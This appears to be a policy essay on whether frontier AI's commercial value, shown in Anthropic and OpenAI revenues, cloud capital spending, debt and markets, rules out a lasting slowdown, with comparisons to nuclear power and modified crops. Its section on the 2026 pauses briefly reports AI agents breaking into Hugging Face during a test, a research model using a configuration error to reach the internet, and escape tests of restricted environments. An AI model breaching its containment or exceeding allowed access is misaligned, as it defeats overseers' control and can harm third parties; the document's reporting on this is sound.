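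Genetically modified crops had a weaker market in Europe than modified medicines even before approvals of the crops stopped. In 1996, European shoppers already thought modified food much less useful than modified medicines, so the halt can't have caused their original lack of interest. Hardly any European farmers had planted modified crops by then, so there is no similar evidence of what the seeds were worth to them.

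### Value in countries that restricted less

Every country with reactors regulates them, but some have kept their rules and designs more stable than the United States did. China is now the most important of these countries. It has 60 reactors in operation and 36 under construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). Reactors there took an average of six years to build between 2012 and 2021, compared with nine worldwide. According to Pielke, the Daya Bay plant, begun in 1987 with imported French technology, cost about $5,180 per kilowatt, while the latest design costs about $1,300.

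*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a comment in *Nature*, links the decline in China's reactor costs to the growing share of parts that China makes itself. It doesn't credit light regulation, and its summary recommends strengthening regulations as well as domestic supply chains. China's experience therefore shows that reactors don't have to be expensive, but it doesn't show that American safety rules made them expensive.

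China's electricity mix also supports Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes. Despite its low cost there, nuclear power supplies only about 5% of the country's electricity, and China has added far more coal, wind and solar power. China's reactors also belong to state-owned companies, which may build them for reasons other than profit.

The best comparison for the crops is between European countries that allowed them. Spanish farmers could plant insect-resistant maize throughout the dispute, and by 2013 it covered roughly a third of the country's maize area. Czech farmers could plant it too, but they never grew much and had stopped by 2017, partly because the harvest was hard to sell. The seed was clearly worth buying in Spain, where corn borers were a problem and feed mills would buy the maize. Elsewhere in Europe, lifting the bans would probably have led to much less planting than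 in the United States.

### Investment around a rule change

If a restriction is holding down a technology's value, investment should fall when the restriction starts and rise when it ends. This is hard to test because other things usually change at the same time. For example, investors put money into gene splicing after NIH relaxed its rules, but patents and tax law had also become more favourable.

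The drop in European field trials after 1998 fits the prediction well, but supermarkets were removing genetically modified ingredients in the same years, and a seed company would have cut its research for that reason alone. American reactor orders don't fit the prediction, since they rose for several years after the rules began to tighten. Utilities may not have realised how expensive the new rules would be, because a reactor takes years to build.

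Two restrictions are now loosening, which should provide better evidence. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States began to rewrite its nuclear licensing rules in 2025 to speed up new designs. Demand rose as well, which makes the effect of the new rules harder to measure. A speaker in a Belfer Center discussion attributes much of the private interest in nuclear power to AI and data centres, citing Microsoft's plan to power data centres from a reopened Three Mile Island reactor. Microsoft signed that deal in 2024, before the new rules.

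Europe's new law on gene-edited plants may be a clearer test, because no similar surge in demand accompanied it. Companies know the rules will change in July 2028, and breeding a crop takes years. If the old rules were the main obstacle, field trials of gene-edited plants should increase well before then.

### How much of the original claim survives

The claim that restrictions last when a technology has little value best fits European shoppers, who saw little use for genetically modified food before governments stopped the crops. It fits European farmers less well, because some of them wanted the seeds and couldn't get them. For American nuclear power, the low value people saw in the 1980s was partly a result of the restriction, so it can't fully explain why the restriction lasted.

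But nuclear power was unusually easy to damage because it had substitutes. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents a unit from coal and 4.5 cents from a reactor. Utilities will prefer reactors and order many of them, but the commercial value is only half a cent a unit. A rule that adds one cent to the cost of nuclear electricity wipes out that value. The same percentage increase would hardly matter for a drug that keeps patients alive and has no substitute. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that substitutes matter, even if regulation did much of the harm.

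Much of nuclear power's value was also social rather than commercial. Lang estimates that faster growth could have prevented 4.2 to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. AI Impacts more cautiously estimates that the countries that held nuclear power back lost $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Utilities couldn't charge people for cleaner air, so this value would have created little commercial pressure to relax the rules even if reactors had stayed cheap.

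Reverse causation makes present-day value look like a better predictor than it is, because restricted technologies now seem less valuable than they were before the restriction. A restriction on a fairly valuable technology can also become more durable over time, as the companies that would fight it shrink or leave. This is less likely when other large markets stay open, because research continues there and people living under the restriction can see the technology's benefits. American farmers, for example, have been able to plant a blight-resistant modified potato since 2017.

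## The money behind frontier AI

Estimates of the commercial value of nuclear power or modified crops have to allow for decades of restriction. Estimates for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of training their successors) need hardly any such allowance, because companies already sell it around the world and few rules have limited their sales. The revenue from those sales is proven value, while the data centres that companies are building for frontier AI are mostly a bet on expected value. Share prices are also mostly a bet on expected value, and a large part of the American economy has come to depend on them.

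### Revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the better-documented accounts because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. Expensive short-term computing contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

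Companies growing this fast often quote a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic put its run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Nobody has audited these figures as annual revenue, and a year's revenue will match them only if customers keep buying at the latest pace. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can cut back quickly, and the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue.

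OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company, and most of its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes its headline figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. In September OpenAI reportedly told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was no higher two months later and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, but names no source. If this is right, OpenAI's run rate did not grow for two months, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in one month.

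OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80.

Losses can mislead even more than revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The charge arose because investors held notes convertible into shares, and those notes rose in value as the company did. Anthropic's operations came close to breaking even. OpenAI reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the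 third quarter, which was larger than its revenue.

Revenue also overstates commercial value when customers have a good alternative. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that rival models are fairly close substitutes. But a rule that held back every developer would hold back rivals' new models too, so customers could lose more than today's competition suggests.

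### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Amazon plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170–190 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The total is more than $720 billion, roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier.

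The credit rating company Moody's expects the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave, a smaller specialist, to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Bank of America thinks the 2027 figure could reach $1.16 trillion.

These sums only indirectly measure how much computing power the companies are adding. Chips and memory have become more expensive, which Meta gave as a reason for raising its forecast earlier in 2026. Some of the money goes to things other than frontier AI, such as advertising systems, ordinary cloud storage and, at Amazon, warehouses. Plans can also change, as when Microsoft trimmed its forecast in the autumn.

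Capital expenditure also appears in the accounts of the company that buys the equipment, even when another company depends on it. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because it rents nearly all its computing power. It has committed to pay about $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure, with some payments running until 2045. Adding that figure to the cloud companies' spending would count many of the same data centres twice.

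Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Google has a similar arrangement. Part of the demand that seems to justify new data centres therefore comes from a customer that their owners are helping to fund. This exaggerates the demand, though some of it is real because Anthropic has paying customers of its own.

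### Growth, savings and debt

AI investment accounted for about half of America's roughly 2% economic growth over the year to September 2026, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Such estimates can be too high if they ignore imports, because gross domestic product counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $60 million on chips made in Taiwan, only $40 million adds to American output.

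Mint reported in November 2025 that Barclays had subtracted imported chips from AI spending in the first half of that year. Even then, AI spending contributed 0.8 percentage points to annualised growth of 1.6%.

But growth would not necessarily have halved without AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that the boom draws capital, electricity and workers away from other industries, according to Asianet Newsable. Without the boom, some of those resources would have gone into houses or cars. AI's contribution to growth also depends on how much spending rises. If the cloud companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their contribution to growth would fall to zero, even if they closed no data centres.

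The stock market is exposed too. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Twenty companies, most of them linked to AI, account for nearly three-quarters of that gain. These gains overstate the value of AI, since Google would still have its search business and Amazon its retail business if AI progress stopped.

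Many people own these shares without choosing to bet on AI. A pension fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds each company in proportion to its market value, so its stake in the AI companies has grown with their share prices. If prices fell, the fund could wait years for them to recover, but someone about to retire on her own savings couldn't. Households also spend more when their shares gain value. JPMorgan Chase estimated in 2025 that rising AI shares had increased American consumer spending by $180 billion, or 0.9%, in a year.

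Debt is the newest kind of exposure. For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of profits. In their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. In mid-2026 the five largest cloud companies had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly fall outside that measure, including about $1 trillion in leases on data centres they had not yet started to use. Those payments are spread over many years, so they aren't comparable to a loan due within a year.

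### How the money could obstruct a slowdown

Once a company has built a data centre, an AI slowdown threatens only the centre's future income, because the construction money is already spent. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and would earn $2.5 billion a year by running models already on sale, or $3.5 billion by running better ones. A freeze on new models would cost its owner $1 billion a year. The owner would have good reason to lobby hard against the freeze, but would have much less at stake than the $10 billion investment suggests.

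Long contracts create more pressure than finished buildings because they still have to be paid. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of computing contracts in its first prospectus. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If a slowdown froze its revenue at October's pace of $81 billion a year, these payments would leave about $10 billion for staff and everything else.

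Anthropic could survive that for a while. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and expected another $104.8 billion from its share sales. A longer freeze would be much harder to survive. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, so it has in effect promised its suppliers that its revenue will keep growing. This gives it far more reason to resist a five-year freeze than a one-year pause. The calculation is pessimistic, since customers could keep buying more of the existing models.

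Shareholders are another possible obstacle to a slowdown, because they can punish managers who let a rival get ahead. At Anthropic their power is limited because the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. On the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure AI systems were safe. He added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

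Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that its business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The pressure on the company therefore comes at least as much from competitors as from shareholders, and a rule that also bound the competitors would relieve some of it.

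Shareholders don't always want companies to move faster. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

Fear of a recession also gives governments a reason to hesitate to slow AI. Barclays estimated in late 2025 that a 20–30% fall in the stock market would take 1 to 1.5 percentage points off American growth over about a year, and that growth would lose another half a point if AI investment stopped rising. Together, these losses would wipe out most or all of the current 2% growth. The effect might now be larger, because the four biggest spenders have roughly doubled their investment since then.

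A president could well refuse to risk that, even if no company lobbied him. But the estimates are for a sudden fall in share prices. A restriction introduced gradually, with years of warning, would give investors and builders time to adjust and might not cause a crash.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants a single, light set of national rules instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees.

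These sums are small by the earlier formula for the cost of delay. If a restriction would cost the industry $10 billion in profits, spending $100 million to oppose it would be worthwhile even if that lowered the chance of the restriction by only one percentage point. Supporters of Proposition 22 raised more than $200 million to protect ride-hailing companies in one state.

Some of the industry's money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. A company that already spends heavily on safety may gain from rules that make its rivals do the same, much as large drug companies can tolerate expensive trials.

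Key4biz interpreted the November midterm elections as a clear popular demand for stricter regulation of data centres. If so, the industry didn't win the public over with its money. But people who object to a data centre because of its noise or higher electricity bills may not care how quickly the models inside it improve, and they might be satisfied if the company built it somewhere else.

### How markets took the calls to slow down

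On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly expressed support. This was a rare chance to see how investors would react to industry leaders asking for a slowdown, but AI shares had been falling since the summer for other reasons, which makes the reaction hard to isolate.

The table shows the main falls. The October figures come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, on a German investors' site, and the November figures come from *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, in Hindustan Times.

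| Period in 2026 | What fell | Fall | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June to 29 July | Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies | 11% | Doubts about the cost of AI, before the calls to slow down |
| 22 June to September | Philadelphia semiconductor index | 19% | The same doubts, then Amodei's letter |
| October, one day | Alphabet | 12.3% | Cloud revenue had doubled, but so much spending worried investors |
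| October, after hours | Amazon | About 7% | Over twelve months, its spending had exceeded its cash income by $42.4 billion |
| 19 November | Nasdaq Composite | 2.3% | Anthropic's first day of trading |

Chip makers' shares began their 19% slide in June, after the index had doubled since the start of the year, so the slide does not measure the market's response to Amodei. NDTV reports only that the debate helped to end a tentative recovery. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had also lost favour with investors before September. Its shares cost 16 times its expected annual profits, compared with an average of 33 times over the previous four years.

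Investors had good reason to treat chip makers and cloud companies differently. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial company Ameriprise, expected slower AI development to reduce capital spending and profits throughout the industry. Chip makers would be hurt first, because their income comes from the cloud companies' capital spending. A cloud company that buys $20 billion less equipment keeps that money and can still rent out its existing data centres. It would be hurt later, if customers wanted less computing power than it had built.

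### Doubts about returns in October and November

When the large cloud companies reported their results in October, investors seemed more worried about overspending than about a slowdown. Amazon's shares fell even though it promised to spend even more in 2027 and reported its cloud division's fastest growth in nearly five years. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day. Shares in Microsoft, which could pay for its own data centres, rose according to one account and hardly moved according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

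High borrowing costs made these doubts more serious. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007, and companies pay higher rates than the government. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* attributes the worldwide selloff in AI shares to rising borrowing costs and to doubts that data centres would pay off quickly enough.

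Anthropic's own share sale was a more direct test of whether calls for a slowdown frighten investors. In October some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, but that was after it disclosed financial details and several weeks after Amodei's letter. In November the company sold shares at $83, above the $70–78 it had first proposed. They closed at $97 on their first day, while the S&P 500 fell for the sixth session in a row. AI progress was at most part of the reason for that wider drop, since all eleven sectors of the index fell and there had been a surprise resignation at Nvidia.

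Investors may have bought the shares because they didn't believe Amodei would slow down, or because they didn't think others would let him. President Trump and the Chinese government had rejected his proposal. EconoTimes reported that the brokerage Wedbush also expected a safety letter from Amodei to make little difference to Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing power in the near term. If investors thought a slowdown was unlikely, their calm reaction is poor evidence of how they would react to one that Congress was about to mandate.

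### How markets could slow AI without a rule

AI's dependence on investors makes governments reluctant to restrict it, but could also slow it without any restriction. The six companies that Moody's studied generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, well below the $800 billion or more they were expected to spend in 2026. They have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings. Moody's warned that higher financing costs could eventually restrain their spending, especially at companies with less room to borrow. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

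OpenAI looks more vulnerable than Anthropic. It has postponed its IPO until 2027, and by December it was seeking at most $20 billion from private investors, less than it had wanted in September. That would cover less than two quarters of operating losses at the recent rate, although OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds.

Slok points out that AI investment has been growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with about 0.5% at the peak of the American housing boom, and that it could shrink just as quickly if demand falls short of expectations. But high interest rates had done little to curb investment by October, and forecasts for 2027 were still rising. Customers also seemed committed, as none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget. Shortages may limit investment sooner than credit does. Chip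 makers have already sold almost all their AI memory for 2027 and 2028, and in parts of northern Virginia a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection.

A crash could make a restriction easier or harder to pass. AI companies would have less money for lobbying and less income to defend, but a government facing a recession would be reluctant to add to the damage. A crash would also slow companies in an order no regulator would choose. Those with the most debt would stop first, however careful they were, while a company with $200 billion in the bank could keep training larger models.

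Nothing would prevent the other companies from starting again once credit became cheaper. American railways and the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s both went through large busts but eventually became as useful as their promoters had promised. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell its chips and data centres, and the buyer could train models on them for much less than the original owner had paid.

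## Whether the money rules out a lasting AI slowdown

A market crash might slow AI only for a while, so a slowdown that holds for years would probably need a government behind it. Many people think the money at stake rules that out, for reasons that amount to a short argument:

1. Frontier AI is worth a great deal, the companies that make it can collect much of that value, and their sales already prove it.
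2. Restrictions on technologies like that soon fail.
3. A restriction on frontier AI would therefore soon fail too.

The first premise is true of the models now on sale. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The premise is less certain for models that nobody has trained yet, because their value is still a forecast. A government could hold back future models and leave today's on sale.

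### Training, sales and construction

Slowing AI can mean restricting the training of more capable models, the sale of existing ones or the construction of data centres.

A ban on sales would provoke the most resistance, because it would take away something people already pay for. Programmers would lose a tool they use every day, and the developer would immediately lose its income. If the ban covered only training, programmers would keep their tool and go without improvements they had never seen, much as New Yorkers kept their existing rides when the city froze licences for new Uber cars in 2018. The developer would lose growth it hoped for, which matters far more to its investors than to its users.

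Limits on new data centres affect both training and sales, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that if a data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere. Chip makers and builders would oppose such limits too.

A government could also let companies train whatever models they like but make them wait before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that this wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the companies would keep building. The delay could still reduce their sales. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches'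 *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### What a year without training would cost

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. If no restriction were imposed and the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month, Anthropic would take in about $141 billion over the next year, because that would be its average run rate ($81 billion plus half of the $120 billion increase).

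| What happens for a year | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $141 billion | None |
| Anthropic withdraws its current models | $0 | $141 billion |
| Training stops and sales stay level | $81 billion | $60 billion |
| Training stops, but existing models still bring in half the expected growth | $111 billion | $30 billion |
| Training stops, sales volume stays level, and open models force a 40% price cut after six months | $65 billion | $76 billion |

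Anyone can download and run an open model, so many firms can sell access to the same one, and competition keeps its price low. The last row shows the case where open models catch up with Anthropic's frozen ones after six months and Anthropic keeps its customers by charging less. Even then, stopping training would cost only a little over half as much as withdrawing the models.

These figures are for revenue, not profit. A company that stopped training would save its training costs and could use the spare chips to serve customers. The result also depends heavily on the growth assumed. If Anthropic's run rate would otherwise grow by 47% a quarter, as its revenue did in the third quarter, a halt to training that left sales flat would lose the company about $112 billion of an expected $193 billion in revenue. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises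 the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation, in which case it would have little growth to lose.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly stayed at about $50 billion from September to November. If it remained flat, OpenAI would lose about $50 billion a year by withdrawing its models and nothing by halting training, though it surely expects its next models to bring in more.

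The cost of a halt to training also depends on its length. With Anthropic's run rate rising by $10 billion a month, a one-year halt that kept sales level would cost the company 43% of the revenue it could otherwise expect over that year. A five-year halt would cost it 79%, or about $1.5 trillion out of $1.9 trillion. For the company's owners, a long halt would therefore be almost as bad as a ban on sales.

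### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's revised safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the view that competition weakens restraint.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier at the time as "sort of paused", though the companies had no formal agreement.

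OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, tightened internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

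OpenAI also shelved a product. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. By late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

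On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, which means making a model reliably do what its makers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

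UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the halt, and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

### What short voluntary pauses can show

The pauses show that a leading AI company can stop some of its training for a few weeks and stay in business. They are weak evidence about whether a company could give up sales, because the companies kept selling. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the month it had planned to begin pretraining its next model.

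Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 5–7%, depending on the account, on the day Amodei disclosed the delay. But Tech Trenches points out that the shares joined MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors had also had time to absorb the news, because Anthropic's October prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month.

A company that pauses voluntarily can choose a length it can afford and end the pause when it likes. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. A two-year legal limit would also give the company reasons to evade it and lobby against it, which its own pause does not.

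In another way, though, a voluntary pause is harder to sustain than a legal one, because rivals can use the time to catch up.

### Amodei's proposals and the replies

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models safer. He wanted independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's, but he didn't ask companies to stop training.

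President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. China's government also rejected the proposal, but that month China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but now wants Congress to pass a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would let regulators block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no figures for those levels. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next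 one, except for safety work.

If a company produced a much better model every six months, and each 90-day wait required by the law added its full length to the schedule, the company would produce one every nine months instead. Its progress would slow by a third for as long as the law remained in force. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Such a law would be more like the American rules on new medicines than Europe's block on genetically modified crops, since companies could eventually sell what they had made.

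Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts it would constrain companies effectively. He thinks a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that gave regulators little information. He also says AI companies haven't fully kept their promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

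A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. The previous week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use a measure called perplexity to coordinate a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough.

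Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that Pachocki names no first threshold and concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still improve its models, much as Genentech avoided the rules on natural genes by building a synthetic one.

By early December, neither the United States nor China had a law limiting how fast companies could improve their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were on sale, and Anthropic's delay had weeks left. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That may help a bill pass, but Trump could veto it.

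### Whether China would take the lead

Barnett and colleagues argue that any country that does without AI will quickly fall behind. This is a good reason not to ban the use of AI, but a weaker objection to slowing the training of new models, because a country could keep using the models it already had.

China could still overtake the United States if only American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind, and adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. By one estimate, this alone should put them 13 months ahead, but Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training on the output of American models.

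If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research would shrink the American lead but probably wouldn't eliminate it. It adds that Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain the revenue that American ones lost.

That conclusion applies best to a modest or short slowdown. Suppose American progress stopped and Chinese companies, with nothing new to copy, progressed at half their usual speed. They would close a seven-month gap in fourteen months. A one-year American halt might leave a small lead, but a five-year halt would require China to stop too, or to be unable to continue.

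### Chips and data centres

Evading a limit on frontier training would be much harder than exporting encryption software, because the training requires huge numbers of advanced chips. Most of the capacity to make them is in Taiwan, mainly at one company, TSMC, and efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Governments that controlled the chip supply could restrict training without inspecting every laboratory.

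Barnett and colleagues unintentionally give some support to this idea. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained it two years later. If inventions follow their prerequisites that closely, governments could delay them by restricting the prerequisites.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, although Chinese companies would gladly buy more. Smuggling and rented computing power abroad have weakened the controls, and the government has sometimes relaxed them. Still, they show that a government can restrict a very profitable trade in AI equipment for several years. It helped that officials saw the controls as a way to stay ahead of China. They would worry that a general slowdown could help China catch up.

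Local limits on data centres have also lasted for years despite strong demand. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began to allow a few efficient ones in 2022. Around Dublin, the grid operator decided in about 2022 to stop considering new data centre connections, initially until 2028. But companies can build elsewhere, and many that couldn't expand in Singapore went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

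A single town's ban on new data centres hardly slows AI. Local limits could matter if enough places adopted them, because each new data centre needs a site, electricity and a grid connection.

### The case that money decides and the case against

Amodei has written about how hard the money makes restraint. In an earlier essay, Quartz reports, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". His company's behaviour partly bears this out. Anthropic did delay its next model, though only by weeks. Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it wouldn't slow down alone. Governments have much at stake too. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says in passing that the market fell so far in November that Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. If that is right, he would probably resist a restriction that threatened a similar fall.

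Grace thinks people exaggerate this kind of pressure. She argues that a delay can be worthwhile even if it can't last forever, and that economic incentives can be resisted even when they are large. She also argues that a dangerous enough AI would have no value to its maker, so a company that expected a model to escape its control and cause a disaster would have no commercial reason to build it. This argument depends on the company recognising the danger in time. Companies that disagree about the risk will also disagree about what a model is worth, and the least worried company will have the most reason to go ahead.

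Some investors may prefer a credible rule. A pension fund that owns shares in every large AI company gains little when one overtakes another, but a disaster that discredited the whole industry would hurt all its holdings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells buyers of its shares that the company must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its work affects. They still bought $81.3 billion worth, but the company expected to grow quickly, so their purchases don't show that they would accept years without growth.

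The second premise, that restrictions on technologies like AI soon fail, is false as a general rule. The American ban on buying kidneys and the proof requirement for medicines have both lasted for decades despite strong demand. But neither required a whole industry to give up most of its expected growth. A rule that left current AI on sale and delayed each new generation by a few months could plausibly last ten years, especially if companies that already met its requirements came to prefer it. A ban on selling today's models, or a ten-year halt to training, would face far more resistance.

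Amodei's delay of a year or two is a harder case. Under the earlier assumptions, a two-year halt to training with flat sales would cost Anthropic about $240 billion, or 60% of its expected revenue. Spreading a delay of one or two years over a longer period would cost less in any one year, because new models would still come out, but the law would have to stay in force through more elections.
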